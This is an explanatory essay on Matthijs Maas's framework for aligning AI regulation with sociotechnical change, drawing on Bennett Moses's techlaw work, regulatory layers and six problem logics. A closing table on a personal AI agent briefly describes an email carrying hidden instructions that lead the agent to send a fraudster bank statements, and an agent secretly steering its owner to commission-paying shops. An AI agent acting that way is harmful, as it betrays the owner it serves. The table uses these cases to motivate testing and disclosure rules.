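# Matthijs Maas's "Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change"

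## The chapter and the legal theory behind it

*Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021) is a chapter by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in Oxford University Press' *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024). Maas argues that regulators should ask how, when and why artificial intelligence (AI) brings about sociotechnical change, meaning a change in what people can do, what they can make or how they can relate to one another once a technology is in use. The answer helps a regulator decide whether a development is a good reason for new rules (the regulatory rationale) and what those rules should be aimed at (the regulatory target). To help with the choice of target, Maas offers six "problem logics", which are types of AI problem that recur across domains.

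Maas was a postdoctoral researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when the centre posted the chapter on 23 June 2021. He is now a senior research fellow at LawAI, a research organisation for law and AI. His LawAI staff profile, *Dr Matthijs M. Maas*, lists earlier work in security think tanks and diplomacy.

Maas first worked out the chapter's argument in a doctoral dissertation, which he submitted to the University of Copenhagen's law faculty in September 2020 and presented in April 2021. In a later post, *‘Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change’ (PhD dissertation)*, he describes sociotechnical change as the first of three lenses on global AI governance. The others are "governance disruption", which covers AI's effects on the workings of international law, and "regime complexity", which covers overlapping global institutions. The handbook chapter uses only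 the first lens and applies it to national as well as international regulation. Maas then rewrote the dissertation as an open-access book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, which Oxford University Press published in September 2025. The book uses all three lenses, and the abstract in LawAI's *OUP Book* lists sociotechnical change first.

Sources give different dates for the handbook. One bibliography lists it as Bullock and Hudson (2022), *The Oxford handbook on AI governance*, which would fit an online release ahead of print. The publisher released the e-book in April 2024 and the hardback on 17 October 2024. The chapter in the hardback presents an argument that Maas posted seventeen months before the launch of ChatGPT, which is a good reason to keep its claims separate from those of the 2025 book.

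### Two approaches in separate silos

Maas argues in the chapter that existing work on AI governance is important but tends to be siloed in two ways.

Under a technology-centric approach, regulators address AI one application at a time, starting from the technology itself. For example, a transport ministry might draft a statute on self-driving cars, with its own rules on testing and liability, while a different body drafts rules on police use of facial recognition. Both bodies have to decide who is responsible for an error that no human made, but they have little occasion to look at each other's solutions.

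Lawyers who take a law-centric approach start from an existing field of law and ask how AI disturbs it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Maas's book, gives two examples: maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and traffic law in many states makes it a crime to leave a car unattended. A maritime lawyer will ask whether an uncrewed ship is still a ship, and a traffic lawyer will ask whether a driverless car is unattended. Each can fix the wording of their own rule without noticing that the other rule has the same problem, which is that its drafters assumed a person would be on board. Harms that fall outside every established field may go unnoticed.

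In the chapter, Maas asks policymakers to complement these approaches rather than drop either one. Both are still needed, since someone has to write the braking standard for self-driving cars and decide whether an uncrewed ship counts as a ship. *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) makes the 2025 book sound more like a replacement, describing a shift away from regulation centred on artefacts. On that account, people who start from the technology exaggerate what is new in an algorithm and give too little weight to familiar problems such as market power and inequality.

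The perspective Maas wants to add comes from techlaw, a young field that Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), describe as the study of how law and technology shape each other's evolution. They concede that it has no settled definition. Its scholars compare across technologies because they think lawyers working on AI may learn from how earlier lawyers dealt with computers or railways.

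### Technology as a source of new conduct

Lyria Bennett Moses of the University of New South Wales is the most important techlaw scholar for this chapter. She began with the old complaint that law cannot keep up with technology. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) found that lawyers had made this complaint about railways, in vitro fertilisation (IVF), computers and the internet, but hardly anyone had explained why law should fall behind. Most inventions cause no legal trouble. For example, traffic rules that predate electric car windows apply equally well to cars that have them.

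Bennett Moses starts from the fact that the state of technology limits in practice which actions people can perform, which objects they can create and which relationships they can form. Law also limits these, by permission and prohibition. Nobody needs a rule about something impossible, but when an invention makes it possible, legal questions arise. She therefore uses the American thinker Donald Schön's 1967 definition of technology as any tool, technique, product or process "by which human capability is extended". She excludes "technologies" such as regulation itself, because a new regulatory technique is already a legal change and asking about its effect on law would be circular.

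IVF is a strong example of the mechanism. It let infertile couples bear and raise a genetically related child, gave rise to a new industry, and created a new entity, the embryo outside the body. People could now store, destroy or fight over that embryo, and legislators had never had reason to say what should happen in those cases. Her contrasting example is the electric can opener. It is faster than a manual one, so it also extends human capability slightly, but it doesn't let people do anything that raises a new legal question.

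Bennett Moses also limits her analysis to technologies that prompt legal change by their very existence. She excludes cases where many small improvements together alter the economy, even though governments may then reform tax or labour law in response. On that test, software that drafts a routine letter slightly faster does not qualify, even if a million such letters cost people their jobs. Maas takes a broader view. According to Rayón-Viña, the 2025 book counts changes in social relations and power structures among the sociotechnical impacts of AI.

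### Four kinds of legal problem

Bennett Moses expects four kinds of legal problems when new conduct becomes possible: a need for special laws, uncertainty about the law, rules that cover too much or too little, and rules that become obsolete.

Railways created a need for special laws. In the nineteenth century, they disrupted communities, concentrated economic power, and endangered their employees and people living along the line. The United States addressed the physical dangers with measures such as the Federal Safety Appliances Act of 1893. Special laws can also encourage a technology. Governments subsidised railway construction, and much later some required health insurers to cover IVF.

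Uncertainty arises when a new thing fits no existing legal category, or fits several. In *Davis v. Davis*, a divorced couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, and a lawyer advising either side beforehand could have done little more than guess at the outcome. The trial judge held that human life begins at conception, treated the embryos much like children in a custody case, and awarded them to the wife. The court of appeals ordered joint control. The state supreme court then held that the embryos were neither persons nor property and decided the case by balancing the couple's interests.

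Law is full of vague words anyway, so Bennett Moses uses two philosophers' notions of "open texture" to distinguish this uncertainty from ordinary vagueness. H.L.A. Hart's example was a rule about "vehicles", which plainly covers cars and may or may not cover roller skates. A thoughtful drafter can deal with the roller skates in advance. Friedrich Waismann described a deeper difficulty. However carefully someone defines a term, a case may still arise that nobody imagined. Unforeseen inventions produce Waismann's kind of uncertainty, which better drafting could not have prevented.

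A clear rule may also cover things it shouldn't or miss things it should cover. Suppose a council bans vehicles from a park to keep it quiet and clean. The ban would exclude a hypothetical "bubble car" that makes no noise, emits nothing and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, but it might allow a noisy, dirty "hover car" that passes above the grass. Her real example is genetic testing. The Americans with Disabilities Act protected people whose impairment limited a major life activity. New tests could then reveal a healthy person's risk of future illness, and an employer might refuse to hire someone because of the result. The federal employment commission said in 1995 that the Act covered such people. The Supreme Court later read the present-tense verb "limits" to exclude disabilities that were only potential, which seemed to leave people rejected over a genetic risk without a remedy.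 Congress passed a separate statute on genetic discrimination in 2008.

A rule becomes obsolete when its premise fails. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, again takes her example from the railways. Property law assumed that a right to cross someone else's land was personal to its holder, and so could not pass to a successor, unless the holder owned property nearby. That made sense for farmers but little sense for a railway company, which needs a lasting right of way wherever the line runs. English law also held that a landowner owned everything above the soil "up to the heavens", which was harmless while nobody else could get up there. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, recounts that a court in 1815 declined to treat a board overhanging a garden as a trespass, because on the same reasoning a balloonist would be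 liable to the occupier of every field he floated over.

The steam railway and the fertility clinic, two very different technologies, thus led to the same four complaints. This is Bennett Moses's best evidence that comparing technologies is worthwhile, though it comes from selected examples. She does not count how often new technologies cause legal problems, and she thinks such problems are relatively rare.

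### Why "technology" makes a poor target

Bennett Moses argued in a 2013 article that if legal problems arise from new conduct, it is odd to aim rules at technology. She returned to the argument in a 2017 chapter on regulating in the face of sociotechnical change, written for a different Oxford handbook. The usual grounds for regulation, such as danger to health or market failure, apply to human activity whether or not it involves new technology. New technology adds change, which can leave existing rules poorly matched to the activity they govern. Maas builds on this later work and takes the phrase "sociotechnical change" from it.

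Bennett Moses had already laid the groundwork in 2007. In *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* she warned against reifying technology, or treating it as a single thing with effects of its own. The contraceptive pill and nuclear power are both technologies, but the legal questions they raise have almost nothing in common. She also thought that focusing too much on the device misleads people. The law professor James Boyle had described journalists calling him for the "internet angle" on ordinary crimes, such as a murder in which the killer lured the victim by email, although nobody would have asked for a telephone angle if the killer had phoned.

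Judges can make the same mistake. Bennett Moses criticises an Australian court that in 1999 refused to restrain a defamatory publication on the internet, out of concern that defamation law varies from place to place. She contrasts it with a Massachusetts court that accepted a name typed at the end of an email as a signature, after looking at what the sender had done and recalling that earlier courts had accepted a typed name on a telegram. The lesson also applies to AI, since a chess program and a system that picks military targets may share many techniques but hardly any legal problems. Maas evidently agrees. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, a self-interview on his newsletter, criticalmaas, he gives "technology" as the most misused word in technology law.

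### The limits of technology-neutral drafting

An obvious remedy is technology neutrality, which means drafting rules around uses and consequences without naming a particular technology. This approach has strong support in the AI debate. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that regulators should target AI systems by their function and consequences, and rely on technical properties only in narrow circumstances. Rules tied to a technical measure go out of date and miss systems that produce the same worrying result by other means. They also encourage developers to switch techniques to avoid them.

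In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses accepts that technology-neutral drafting may properly cover the technologies that exist when a legislature acts. She doubts that it will keep doing so as technology changes, and her examples support that doubt. A rule that gives custody of a child to its "mother" mentions no technology, but the word became ambiguous when IVF allowed one woman to provide the egg and another to carry the child. The doctrine that landowners own the space above their land up to the heavens mentioned no technology either. Neutral wording still rests on assumptions about what people can do, and drafters usually don't realize they are making them.

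A legislature could use still more general language and enact its goal directly, banning disturbing noise in the park without mentioning vehicles. This rule would still work if hover cars arrived, but it would be harder for visitors to follow and for officials to apply, and it might unintentionally ban an election rally. Rayón-Viña sees the same tension in Maas's 2025 book between rules general enough to last and rules precise enough to apply consistently, and calls it perhaps the most problematic part of his account of how AI disrupts law.

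Bennett Moses's solution is to rely less on statutes. She wants the whole legal system, including administrative agencies, law reform bodies and the courts, to keep treating different technologies fairly as they evolve. Her 2003 article gives a good example from the courts. In 1955 English judges had to decide when a contract accepted by telex was formed. The law had one rule for letters and another for telephone calls, and telex was written like a letter but instantaneous like a call. Parliament had not addressed the question, but the judges still had to decide the case. They chose the telephone rule, which settled the question for lawyers from then on. Bennett Moses admits that courts work slowly and piecemeal, and that they cannot find the best solution to every problem by themselves.

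## When an AI development justifies new regulation

In *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change*, Maas bases the case for new regulation on sociotechnical change. An AI system does not justify regulation just because it is new, powerful or in the news.

A regulator can turn this idea into a test by asking four questions in order:

1. What can people now do, or be to one another, that they could not before?
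2. Does that change create a recognised ground for regulating?
3. Does existing law already deal with it?
4. If not, what kind of legal change would?

This sequence is a reconstruction from Maas's work and the techlaw scholarship behind it. The inquiry can end early, because a technology is no reason to write a new rule if nobody's conduct or exposure to harm has changed, if the change is not a ground for regulating, or if existing law is adequate.

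### What people can now do

Leenes (2026), in *Regulating the new*, a textbook from Tilburg University, asks which features of a self-driving car matter to a regulator. The brand, colour and number of wheels don't, but the absence of a driver in the usual sense may well matter, since many traffic rules set out what a driver must do.

Changes in relationships are easier to miss than changes in conduct. Data & Society's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) describes how Tavistock Institute researchers interviewed coal miners and found that their traditional work in small, stable teams, though dangerous drudgery, was integral to their social cohesion and identity. Anyone who judged a new mining method only by how much coal it produced would have overlooked its effect on those teams.

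According to Rayón-Viña, Maas's 2025 book divides AI into a "sociotechnical stack" of four layers: computational techniques, the capabilities they produce, the applications of those capabilities in particular industries, and the resulting changes in behaviour, social relations and power. Many improvements in technique never lead to changes in the fourth layer, and an improvement matters to the regulator only once it does.

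Suppose a new model scores ten points higher than its predecessor on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Its users still have it edit emails and summarise reports, as they did with the old model. Nobody can do anything new with it, and its use raises no new legal questions. The higher score may be a good reason to monitor how people use the model, but it does not yet justify new regulation.

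"Nudification" apps, which use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, are the opposite case. A developer can make one without any technical advance, by adding a simple menu to an image model that has been public for years. Yet the app lets a fourteen-year-old produce a sexual image of a classmate in a minute. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that an EU ban on such apps had started to apply.

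A technical advance is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a regulatory rationale. In *The technology triad*, Hopster and Maas (2023) argue that even if AI made no further progress, which they think implausible, the spread of existing techniques and their integration into digital infrastructure would be enough to change society extensively.

The nudification app is a harder case for Bennett Moses's narrower test. Skilled people could fake a nude photograph long before AI, so one could argue that the app, like her electric can opener, only makes an old task quicker. Maas's broader view handles it better because a regulator following him also asks who is exposed to harm. An app that makes a forgery in a minute puts every pupil in a school at risk, whereas few people were likely targets when the same forgery took a skilled editor an afternoon.

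### Grounds for regulating

New conduct is often harmless or welcome, so regulators need a further reason to step in. An app that describes a room aloud to a blind person, for example, lets that person do something new but does little to justify a new law. Bennett Moses argues that the usual reasons for regulating apply to human activity of any kind, so the list of reasons need not be specific to AI.

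Some justifications for new regulation come from economics. Network Law Review's *Governing Hyperobjects* lists the standard market failures as externalities, information asymmetries and public goods. An externality is a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction. The nudification app is an example, because the developer and the customer both get what they want while the person in the picture is harmed. An information asymmetry exists when one side of a deal knows much more than the other, as when a patient can't tell whether anyone has tested a medical chatbot. Public goods are things that people can enjoy without paying for them, so markets supply too few. *Governing Hyperobjects* nevertheless finds that the market-failure approach has profound limitations for regulating AI.

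Other grounds come from law and ethics. Danger to health and safety is one of the oldest, and it prompted much of the railway legislation. Hopster and Maas name privacy, non-discrimination, democracy, human dignity and environmental sustainability among the public values that AI can violate. Most of what is wrong with the nudification app is that it violates the victim's privacy and dignity, and describing it only as an externality would leave that out. AI can also damage the legal order itself. In Rayón-Viña's account of the 2025 book, people can use AI to manipulate public opinion, undermine trust in elections and exploit the weaknesses of international institutions.

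Rayón-Viña also reports that the 2025 book links the need to intervene to the six problem logics: ethical challenges, security threats, physical safety risks, structural changes, common benefits and governance disruption. The 2021 chapter uses them to choose a target, but they can plausibly serve both purposes, since a physical safety risk is a reason to act and also suggests what sort of rule would help. The list includes common benefits, and governments do sometimes intervene to secure a benefit, as they did when they subsidised railways.

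### Whether existing law already copes

A ground for regulating does not by itself justify new law, because general law already forbids much harmful conduct. Hopster and Maas distinguish first-order problems, which existing norms can settle, from second-order disruptions, which call the norms themselves into question. How the law on conduct in war applies to an autonomous weapon is a first-order problem. However, some scholars argue that the law of war doesn't fit such weapons because nobody can be responsible for what they do. If they are right, the weapons cause a second-order disruption, which can't be resolved by applying the existing rules more carefully.

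*Architecture Without an Architect?* argues that most AI problems are familiar. AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that fall within existing jurisdictions, whereas space travel and the early internet opened up unknown territory. On this view, states can deal with biased or unsafe AI by making human rights law and product liability law apply to it. The real gaps are the lack of red lines for AI that humans could not control or contain, and of rules ensuring that someone can trace an AI system's actions to a person, company or state.

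The law may fail to punish a harm it already recognises, such as fraud, when software causes it. Criminal law usually requires *mens rea*, or a guilty mind. Hopster and Maas mention automated trading agents that arrive at fraudulent strategies on their own. The firm that deployed the agents may have intended only to make money, and a court can't find a guilty mind in the software. There may then be nobody to convict, even though the victims lose money just as they would in an ordinary fraud.

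A gap in the law may also harm no one. Trade lawyers are genuinely uncertain whether a "robot lawyer" is a good or a service, but a ministry with limited staff would want to know whom that uncertainty harms before drafting rules. Hopster and Maas criticise law-centric work for giving too much attention to legally interesting puzzles and edge cases, which makes it a poor guide to priorities.

Existing law leaves a more serious gap in the case of the nudification app. A law against sharing intimate photographs might not cover AI-generated images. Even if it did, the victim could act only after somebody had made and shared the image, and the app would remain on sale.

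### Analogy, extension or a new rule

Hopster and Maas draw on Crootof and Ard for three ways in which a legal system can respond when technology unsettles its rules.

Officials and courts can deal with the technology under existing rules, often by analogy, as when they treat autonomous weapons like other weapons and apply existing weapons law. Analogy is quick and doesn't require a legislature to act, but it can hide what is new. Autonomous weapons, for example, can select their own targets, which rifles cannot do. People may also choose different analogies, as regulators did when they variously classified cryptocurrencies as currencies, securities and commodities. Maas lists the pitfalls of courts' analogies among the topics of his 2025 book.

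Lawmakers and courts can also extend or modify an existing rule. Hopster and Maas give the example of American copyright law, which restricts copying "by any method now known or later developed" and so covers new technologies. The example is slightly odd because that wording was in the statute from the start, so a court that applies it to a new kind of copier does not change the rule. Applying a rule and extending it are often hard to distinguish.

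Finally, lawmakers can write new rules, as the EU did with its AI Act, a general statute on AI. Hopster and Maas do not think any one of these responses is always best, and a single measure can combine them. The EU's ban on nudification apps, for example, is a new prohibition, but lawmakers added it by amending the existing AI Act.

### Leenes's longer sequence

The chapters of *Regulating the new* follow Leenes's model of the stages a regulator has to go through to steer sociotechnical change. They start with why technologies matter and how to assess sociotechnical change. The next stages are defining and framing the problem, consulting ethical theory, finding gaps in existing law, and considering the justifications for regulating. The remaining chapters cover governing innovation, choosing instruments, and securing legitimacy and public acceptance. Chesterman (2023) has a much shorter scheme: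 why regulation is necessary, when the rules should change, and how regulation might work.

The stage at which the regulator frames the problem is the most useful addition to the four questions. Leenes describes a "call-to-regulate" reflex, in which people demand new rules before anyone has looked at the existing ones. Companies often join in. In 2016, the head of Google's self-driving car programme urged Congress to replace a patchwork of state laws with a single national framework, and Uber was supporting state rules for its own industry. Leenes comments that such companies want regulation that favours them. A regulator who accepts a company's account of the problem may end up solving the company's problem, even after answering every later question correctly.

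Leenes also considers existing law before justifications, the reverse of the order in the test above. A regulator who starts with the law may find gaps that harm nobody, and one who starts with the harm may propose a bill against something already illegal. The order probably matters little as long as the regulator asks both questions.

A more serious concern, raised by Rayón-Viña, is that Maas's framework needs analytical skills and coordination across sectors that many public administrations lack. Leenes's own model proved demanding for students with legal training, and he turned it into a board-and-card game in which teams of five play the European Commission. A ministry facing political pressure and a shortage of specialists will find this kind of analysis harder than students do.

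### The case for leaving the law alone

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general", so legislators should rarely write new rules. American law already compensates people for wrongful harm, enforces their contracts, protects their property and punishes crime. Fraud committed with a chatbot, for example, is already illegal. Dickinson thinks that these general rules are as suited to ChatGPT and deepfakes as they were to earlier inventions, and that courts should develop them case by case.

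Part of the argument is a historical pattern in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it. The Catholic Church hailed the printing press as a "divine art" and later feared that it would undermine the Church's authority. Dickinson finds similar alarm about novels, comic books, film, radio and video games. These cases show that lawmakers are prone to overreact, but they don't show how often legislation was justified. The American railway safety law of 1893, for example, responded to a real danger that a new technology posed to railway workers.

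Dickinson's argument about institutions is stronger. Legislators can't gather the detailed, fast-changing information needed to write good rules for AI. Large companies have more to gain from shaping those rules than any ordinary voter. Once an agency issues a rule, cumbersome procedures make it hard to update. Dickinson gives the example of a 2024 Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify their users' ages. The small platform Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply.

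New statutes can also cover much more than anyone intended. *Architecture Without an Architect?* gives the example of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, which, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse or visiting non-work websites on an office computer.

In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser respond to the worry about premature rules. They argue that lawmakers have more than one chance to regulate AI, since people can change regulations as they learn more. How easily they can do so depends on the institution. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and had amended it by the time the nudification ban began to apply, which suggests that a determined legislature can move fairly quickly. Dickinson's concern about slow procedures is mainly about American agencies.

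Maas and Dickinson agree that a regulator should look at existing law first, and that a technology's novelty alone doesn't justify a new law. Leenes is sympathetic to this view and cites *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, in which the US Supreme Court held in 2023 that the foundation's licensing of Warhol's image of the musician Prince was not fair use. The Court needed only ordinary copyright doctrine to decide the case, but the dispute did not involve AI, so it is weak evidence that the doctrine can handle companies copying millions of pictures to train a model.

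Maas and Dickinson differ on what to do when a harm has no obvious plaintiff. A damages claim needs an injured person who can identify the wrongdoer and afford to sue. That may work for someone defamed by a chatbot, but it works badly for a gradual shift of power from workers to employers or a loss of trust in elections. Maas's framework counts such structural changes among the things that may justify intervention. His 2025 book also covers international governance, where no system of courts builds up general law as American judges do. Dickinson's article does expose an omission in the four questions, which help a regulator decide whether existing law falls short but not whether the legislature is likely to do any better. A regulator could reasonably add that question before drafting.

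Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, take the opposite position to Dickinson. They argue that AI's opacity, autonomy and systemic risks demand rules specific to the technology, and challenge Judge Frank Easterbrook's argument that a special law for cyberspace would be as unnecessary as a "law of the horse". Maas's test gives a regulator a reason to doubt this as a general claim, because opacity matters a great deal when a bank can't explain why it refused a loan but hardly at all when a program recommends a film.

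### When the values change too

The grounds for regulating depend on values, which technology can also change. Hopster and Maas illustrate this with the contraceptive pill. Activists promoted its invention for social and moral reasons, but by separating sex from pregnancy, it changed sexual morals far more than they expected. A regulator who judged the pill by the morals of the day would have relied on a standard that the pill was about to change.

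Hopster and Maas's "technology triad" is a model of how technology, values and regulation shape one another. Techlaw tends to leave out values and technology ethics tends to leave out law, so scholars in both fields can miss effects that pass through the element they omit. In the paper's historical example, the idea of privacy as secrecy lost some of its appeal as companies collected more personal data. The EU then adopted the General Data Protection Regulation in 2016 to protect privacy, but in practice it has often protected something closer to the "appropriate flow" of information. On this account, digital technology put pressure on the existing idea of privacy, and the law influenced how that idea changed.

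Generative AI may also change how people think about creativity and achievement. Hopster and Maas discuss how people still blame the user of a language model for bad output but give the user less credit for good output. As more jobs consist of supervising such models, workers may find it harder to claim the results as their own achievement. That could change what people regard as meaningful work and eventually give lawmakers a reason, which few of them would think of today, to revise employment law.

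Hopster and Maas call their two cases indicative and incomplete, and the privacy case in particular doesn't separate the effect of the regulation from everything else that shaped European attitudes in those years. Within these limits, the objection is sound, but it affects some grounds for regulation much more than others. A broken leg will count as a harm whatever people come to think about AI. A regulator who wants to protect "privacy" or "creativity", however, should state which understanding of the word the rule relies on and check later whether people still share it.

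Legal analysis alone cannot settle such questions. Where AI may be changing what people mean by creativity, Hopster and Maas recommend wider public participation or expert debate about what regulation is for. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) goes further, basing its whole framework for policymakers on deliberation, with freedom replacing responsibility as the guiding value. Deliberation is also limited, because the people taking part live with the same technology and their values may be shifting too. This hardly matters for a fake nude of a classmate, which almost anyone would recognise as harmful, but it may determine whether people see any harm in AI-generated art.

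## What AI regulation should aim at

Suppose a government has decided that nudification apps justify a new law. It could forbid the image-generation technique behind the apps, make developers block nude pictures of real people, ban the sale of the apps, punish anyone who makes such a picture, or require social media companies to remove such pictures within a few hours. The harm to the person in the picture is a good reason for any of these measures, so the government needs another basis for choosing between them.

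Each measure would have a different drawback. A ban on the technique would also stop people from restoring old family photographs. Criminal penalties might deter an adult but have little effect on a fourteen-year-old. A duty to take pictures down would help only after classmates have seen them.

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) divides a regulation's scope into what it covers, whom it binds, where it applies and when. It advises policymakers not to use the term "AI" to define what a regulation covers, because the term lacks a good definition. Maas's report *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes technological, sociotechnical and regulatory purposes for defining AI. A definition that helps engineers compare two systems may be of little use to a judge deciding whether a statute covers either.

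Maas offers two tools for choosing a target. Regulators can use the four layers in his 2025 book to decide where a rule should apply, and the six problem logics to identify what kind of problem the rule has to solve.

### Four layers at which a rule can apply

Facial recognition is a convenient example because a legislature could plausibly regulate it at any of the four layers. The illustrative rules below do not come from Maas.

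The lowest layer consists of computational techniques, the algorithms and methods that make a machine's decisions faster or more accurate. Facial recognition relies on neural networks that turn a picture of a face into a list of numbers, which a computer can compare with other lists. A law that forbade companies to run such networks on images of people would also cover software that looks for tumours in medical scans. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* calls this fault over-inclusiveness. The law would also miss a company that recognised faces by another method. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the 2025 book is sceptical of bans on AI techniques because the techniques either have both civilian and military uses or don't correspond neatly to identifiable harms.

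Techniques produce capabilities, which are functions that can complement or replace human performance. One such capability is identifying a stranger from a photograph. A rule against selling software that can do this would apply regardless of the technique used. However, it would stop the police from using the software to find a missing child as well as stopping a stalker from using it to find a woman who has moved away from him.

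An application is the use of a capability in a particular domain or industry. For example, lawmakers could require the police to get a judge's permission before using facial recognition on live camera footage. This rule is precise, and its drafters can weigh the benefits and risks of a single use, but it would not cover a shopping centre that scans customers or a landlord who scans visitors. If lawmakers add a rule for each of these, they will end up with the application-by-application regulation that Maas criticises.

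Even one application can be hard to define. States began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014, and a group of government experts has met every year since 2017. *Architecture Without an Architect?* attributes the halting progress particularly to arguments over what counts as a "lethal autonomous weapon system" and what "meaningful human control" means.

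The top layer consists of sociotechnical impacts. For example, people may stay away from demonstrations if they think cameras will identify them. A legislature could forbid public authorities to deter peaceful protest through any form of surveillance, including facial recognition, drones and informers. But police would not know from the rule which cameras they could use, and a court would struggle to establish why people had stayed at home.

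Maas bases the case for regulation on sociotechnical change, but not every rule has to target that top layer, because a change in people's lives may be easiest to prevent at a lower one. For advanced AI, Maas prefers to focus on capabilities. *Architecture Without an Architect?* reports that red lines have historically been more effective than bans on techniques, though their drafters have to specify the harm they want to avoid. One red line that seems to be gaining support covers a single application, the use of AI in nuclear command and control.

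The layers do not determine who has to comply. A rule about identifying strangers could bind the company that develops the software ("upstream") or the shop that uses it ("downstream"), and the 2025 book weighs the two approaches using past examples. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* similarly compares "intervention sites", including data, models, applications and policies. It finds many criticisms of model-level regulation compelling, including the complaint that constraints on models can block useful products while preventing little harm. Data, which has no layer of its own in Maas's stack, may be the best target for regulating facial recognition, because a company that wants to identify strangers first needs a huge collection of labelled photographs.

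The four-layer stack is best attributed to the 2025 book. The abstract of *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* already refers to AI applications and the patterns of sociotechnical change they enable. These correspond to the top two layers, but the abstract does not mention a stack or a separate layer of capabilities.

### The six problem logics

The problem logics predate the stack, and Maas's post on his dissertation says that its section 4.4 sets them out for six types of AI governance challenge. Rayón-Viña considers the most interesting contribution of this part of the book to be the question behind them, which is what kind of problem a regulator is facing. The regulator identifies the logic prevailing in a case and chooses legal or institutional instruments to suit it.

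The definitions, causes and responses below are a reconstruction from Maas's labels and related work, except where the text attributes them to Maas.

Ethical challenges arise when people use AI in ways that infringe rights or important values, even if the system works as its maker intended. For example, an employer's software might rank women below equally qualified men because it learned from the employer's past decisions. The causes are choices by developers and employers, such as which data to train on and whether to automate the decision. Suitable responses include a duty to test for discrimination, a right to have a person reconsider the decision and, for the worst uses, a ban. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) reports that Google adjusted a racially biased algorithm but did not make the more fundamental changes needed to prevent bias in general, which is a reason to require testing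 for discrimination in advance.

Security threats involve an adversary, who either uses AI to harm someone or attacks an AI system. A fraudster might clone a man's voice and phone his grandmother to ask for money. This can happen because the fraudster wants to steal, the tool is available and the grandmother cannot check who is calling. Making the software more reliable would only make the fraud more convincing. A government can instead punish fraudsters, restrict access to voice cloning or have banks delay unusual transfers.

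Safety risks involve harm that nobody intends. A self-driving car might fail to recognise a pedestrian in heavy snow because its developers trained it mostly on dry roads, and the person supervising it might have stopped paying attention after months without an incident. Greater reliability does help with these risks, so the natural responses are testing, monitoring, a way for people to take control, and liability for the manufacturer. Rayón-Viña calls this category "physical safety risks". She drafted her review in Spanish, where *seguridad* can mean safety or security, so she may have added the adjective only to separate the two. Read narrowly, "physical" would exclude a program that empties someone's savings account by mistake, even though much the same remedies would help.

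Structural shifts are changes in incentives or power that can do damage even when every system works and every user obeys the law. One political campaign showing each voter a different advertisement may have little effect, but if every campaign does it, voters no longer see the same promises and can't easily argue about them. A campaign that abstains may lose, so the rule has to bind all of them, for instance by limiting targeting or requiring a public archive of every advertisement. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* observes that the public and regulators concentrated on data sharing and left political micro-targeting free to spread. It argues that no individual could be held accountable for the broader effects, because their causes are structural.

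Regulators seem to neglect this type of problem. National Board of Trade Sweden's *Collective Societal Risks* (2026) argues that EU rules focus on technical risks, illegal content and harm to individuals, and so miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems on society. The MIT AI Risk Repository has compared how many documents in AGORA, a dataset of AI governance documents, cover each risk. Security vulnerabilities and lack of robustness are among the most covered, while the centralisation of power and economic and cultural devaluation are among the least.

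Common benefits are goods that AI could provide but that nobody has enough reason to supply alone. A flood-warning system might save lives in five countries along a river, yet each government would rather let another pay for it. The answer is joint funding and shared data, and a regulator who thinks only about restrictions will overlook the problem. The 2025 book surveys ways to use AI to monitor compliance with arms control, human rights and environmental law. Even so, *Architecture Without an Architect?* finds that when Maas discusses AI governance as a global public good, he mostly means standards of behaviour and restraints on bad actors.

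Governance disruption is the category that the 2025 book develops furthest. Rayón-Viña reports that it covers situations in which technology undermines the substance of law, the processes for making and applying it, or the political foundations of its legitimacy. The book distinguishes three dynamics:

- Development: AI exposes gaps or grey areas that force the law to evolve.
- Displacement: AI automates or replaces established legal practices.
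- Destruction: AI contributes to the erosion of an existing regime, for example because political interests prevent the law from adapting.

These call for different responses. A legislature can fill a gap, but displacement raises the question of which legal tasks to automate. In his self-interview on criticalmaas, Maas says that only the entirely uncontested parts of international law are suitable for automation, and even there he excludes systems that people could easily fool with corrupted data. Destruction is harder to remedy with a new rule, because the political interests that block reform of the old regime may also block its replacement.

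### An illustration: a personal AI agent

In an example that is not from Maas, an AI agent can read and send its owner's email and buy things with her bank card. Sorting the agent's possible problems by problem logic leads to six quite different rules.

| Problem logic | What could happen | A rule that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety risk | The agent misreads a message and books a non-refundable flight for the wrong month. | The provider must ask the owner to confirm large purchases and must pay for the agent's mistakes. |
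| Security threat | A fraudster hides instructions in an email, and the agent sends him the owner's bank statements. | The provider must test the agent against such attacks before releasing it. |
| Ethical challenge | The agent steers the owner towards shops that secretly pay its provider a commission. | The provider must put the owner's interests first and disclose any payments from sellers. |
| Structural shift | Most households use one of two agents, and shops that neither agent favours go out of business. | The competition authority can make large providers treat all sellers on equal terms. |
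| Common benefit | An agent could fill in government forms for blind people, but official websites block it. | Public bodies must give authorised agents access to their online services. |
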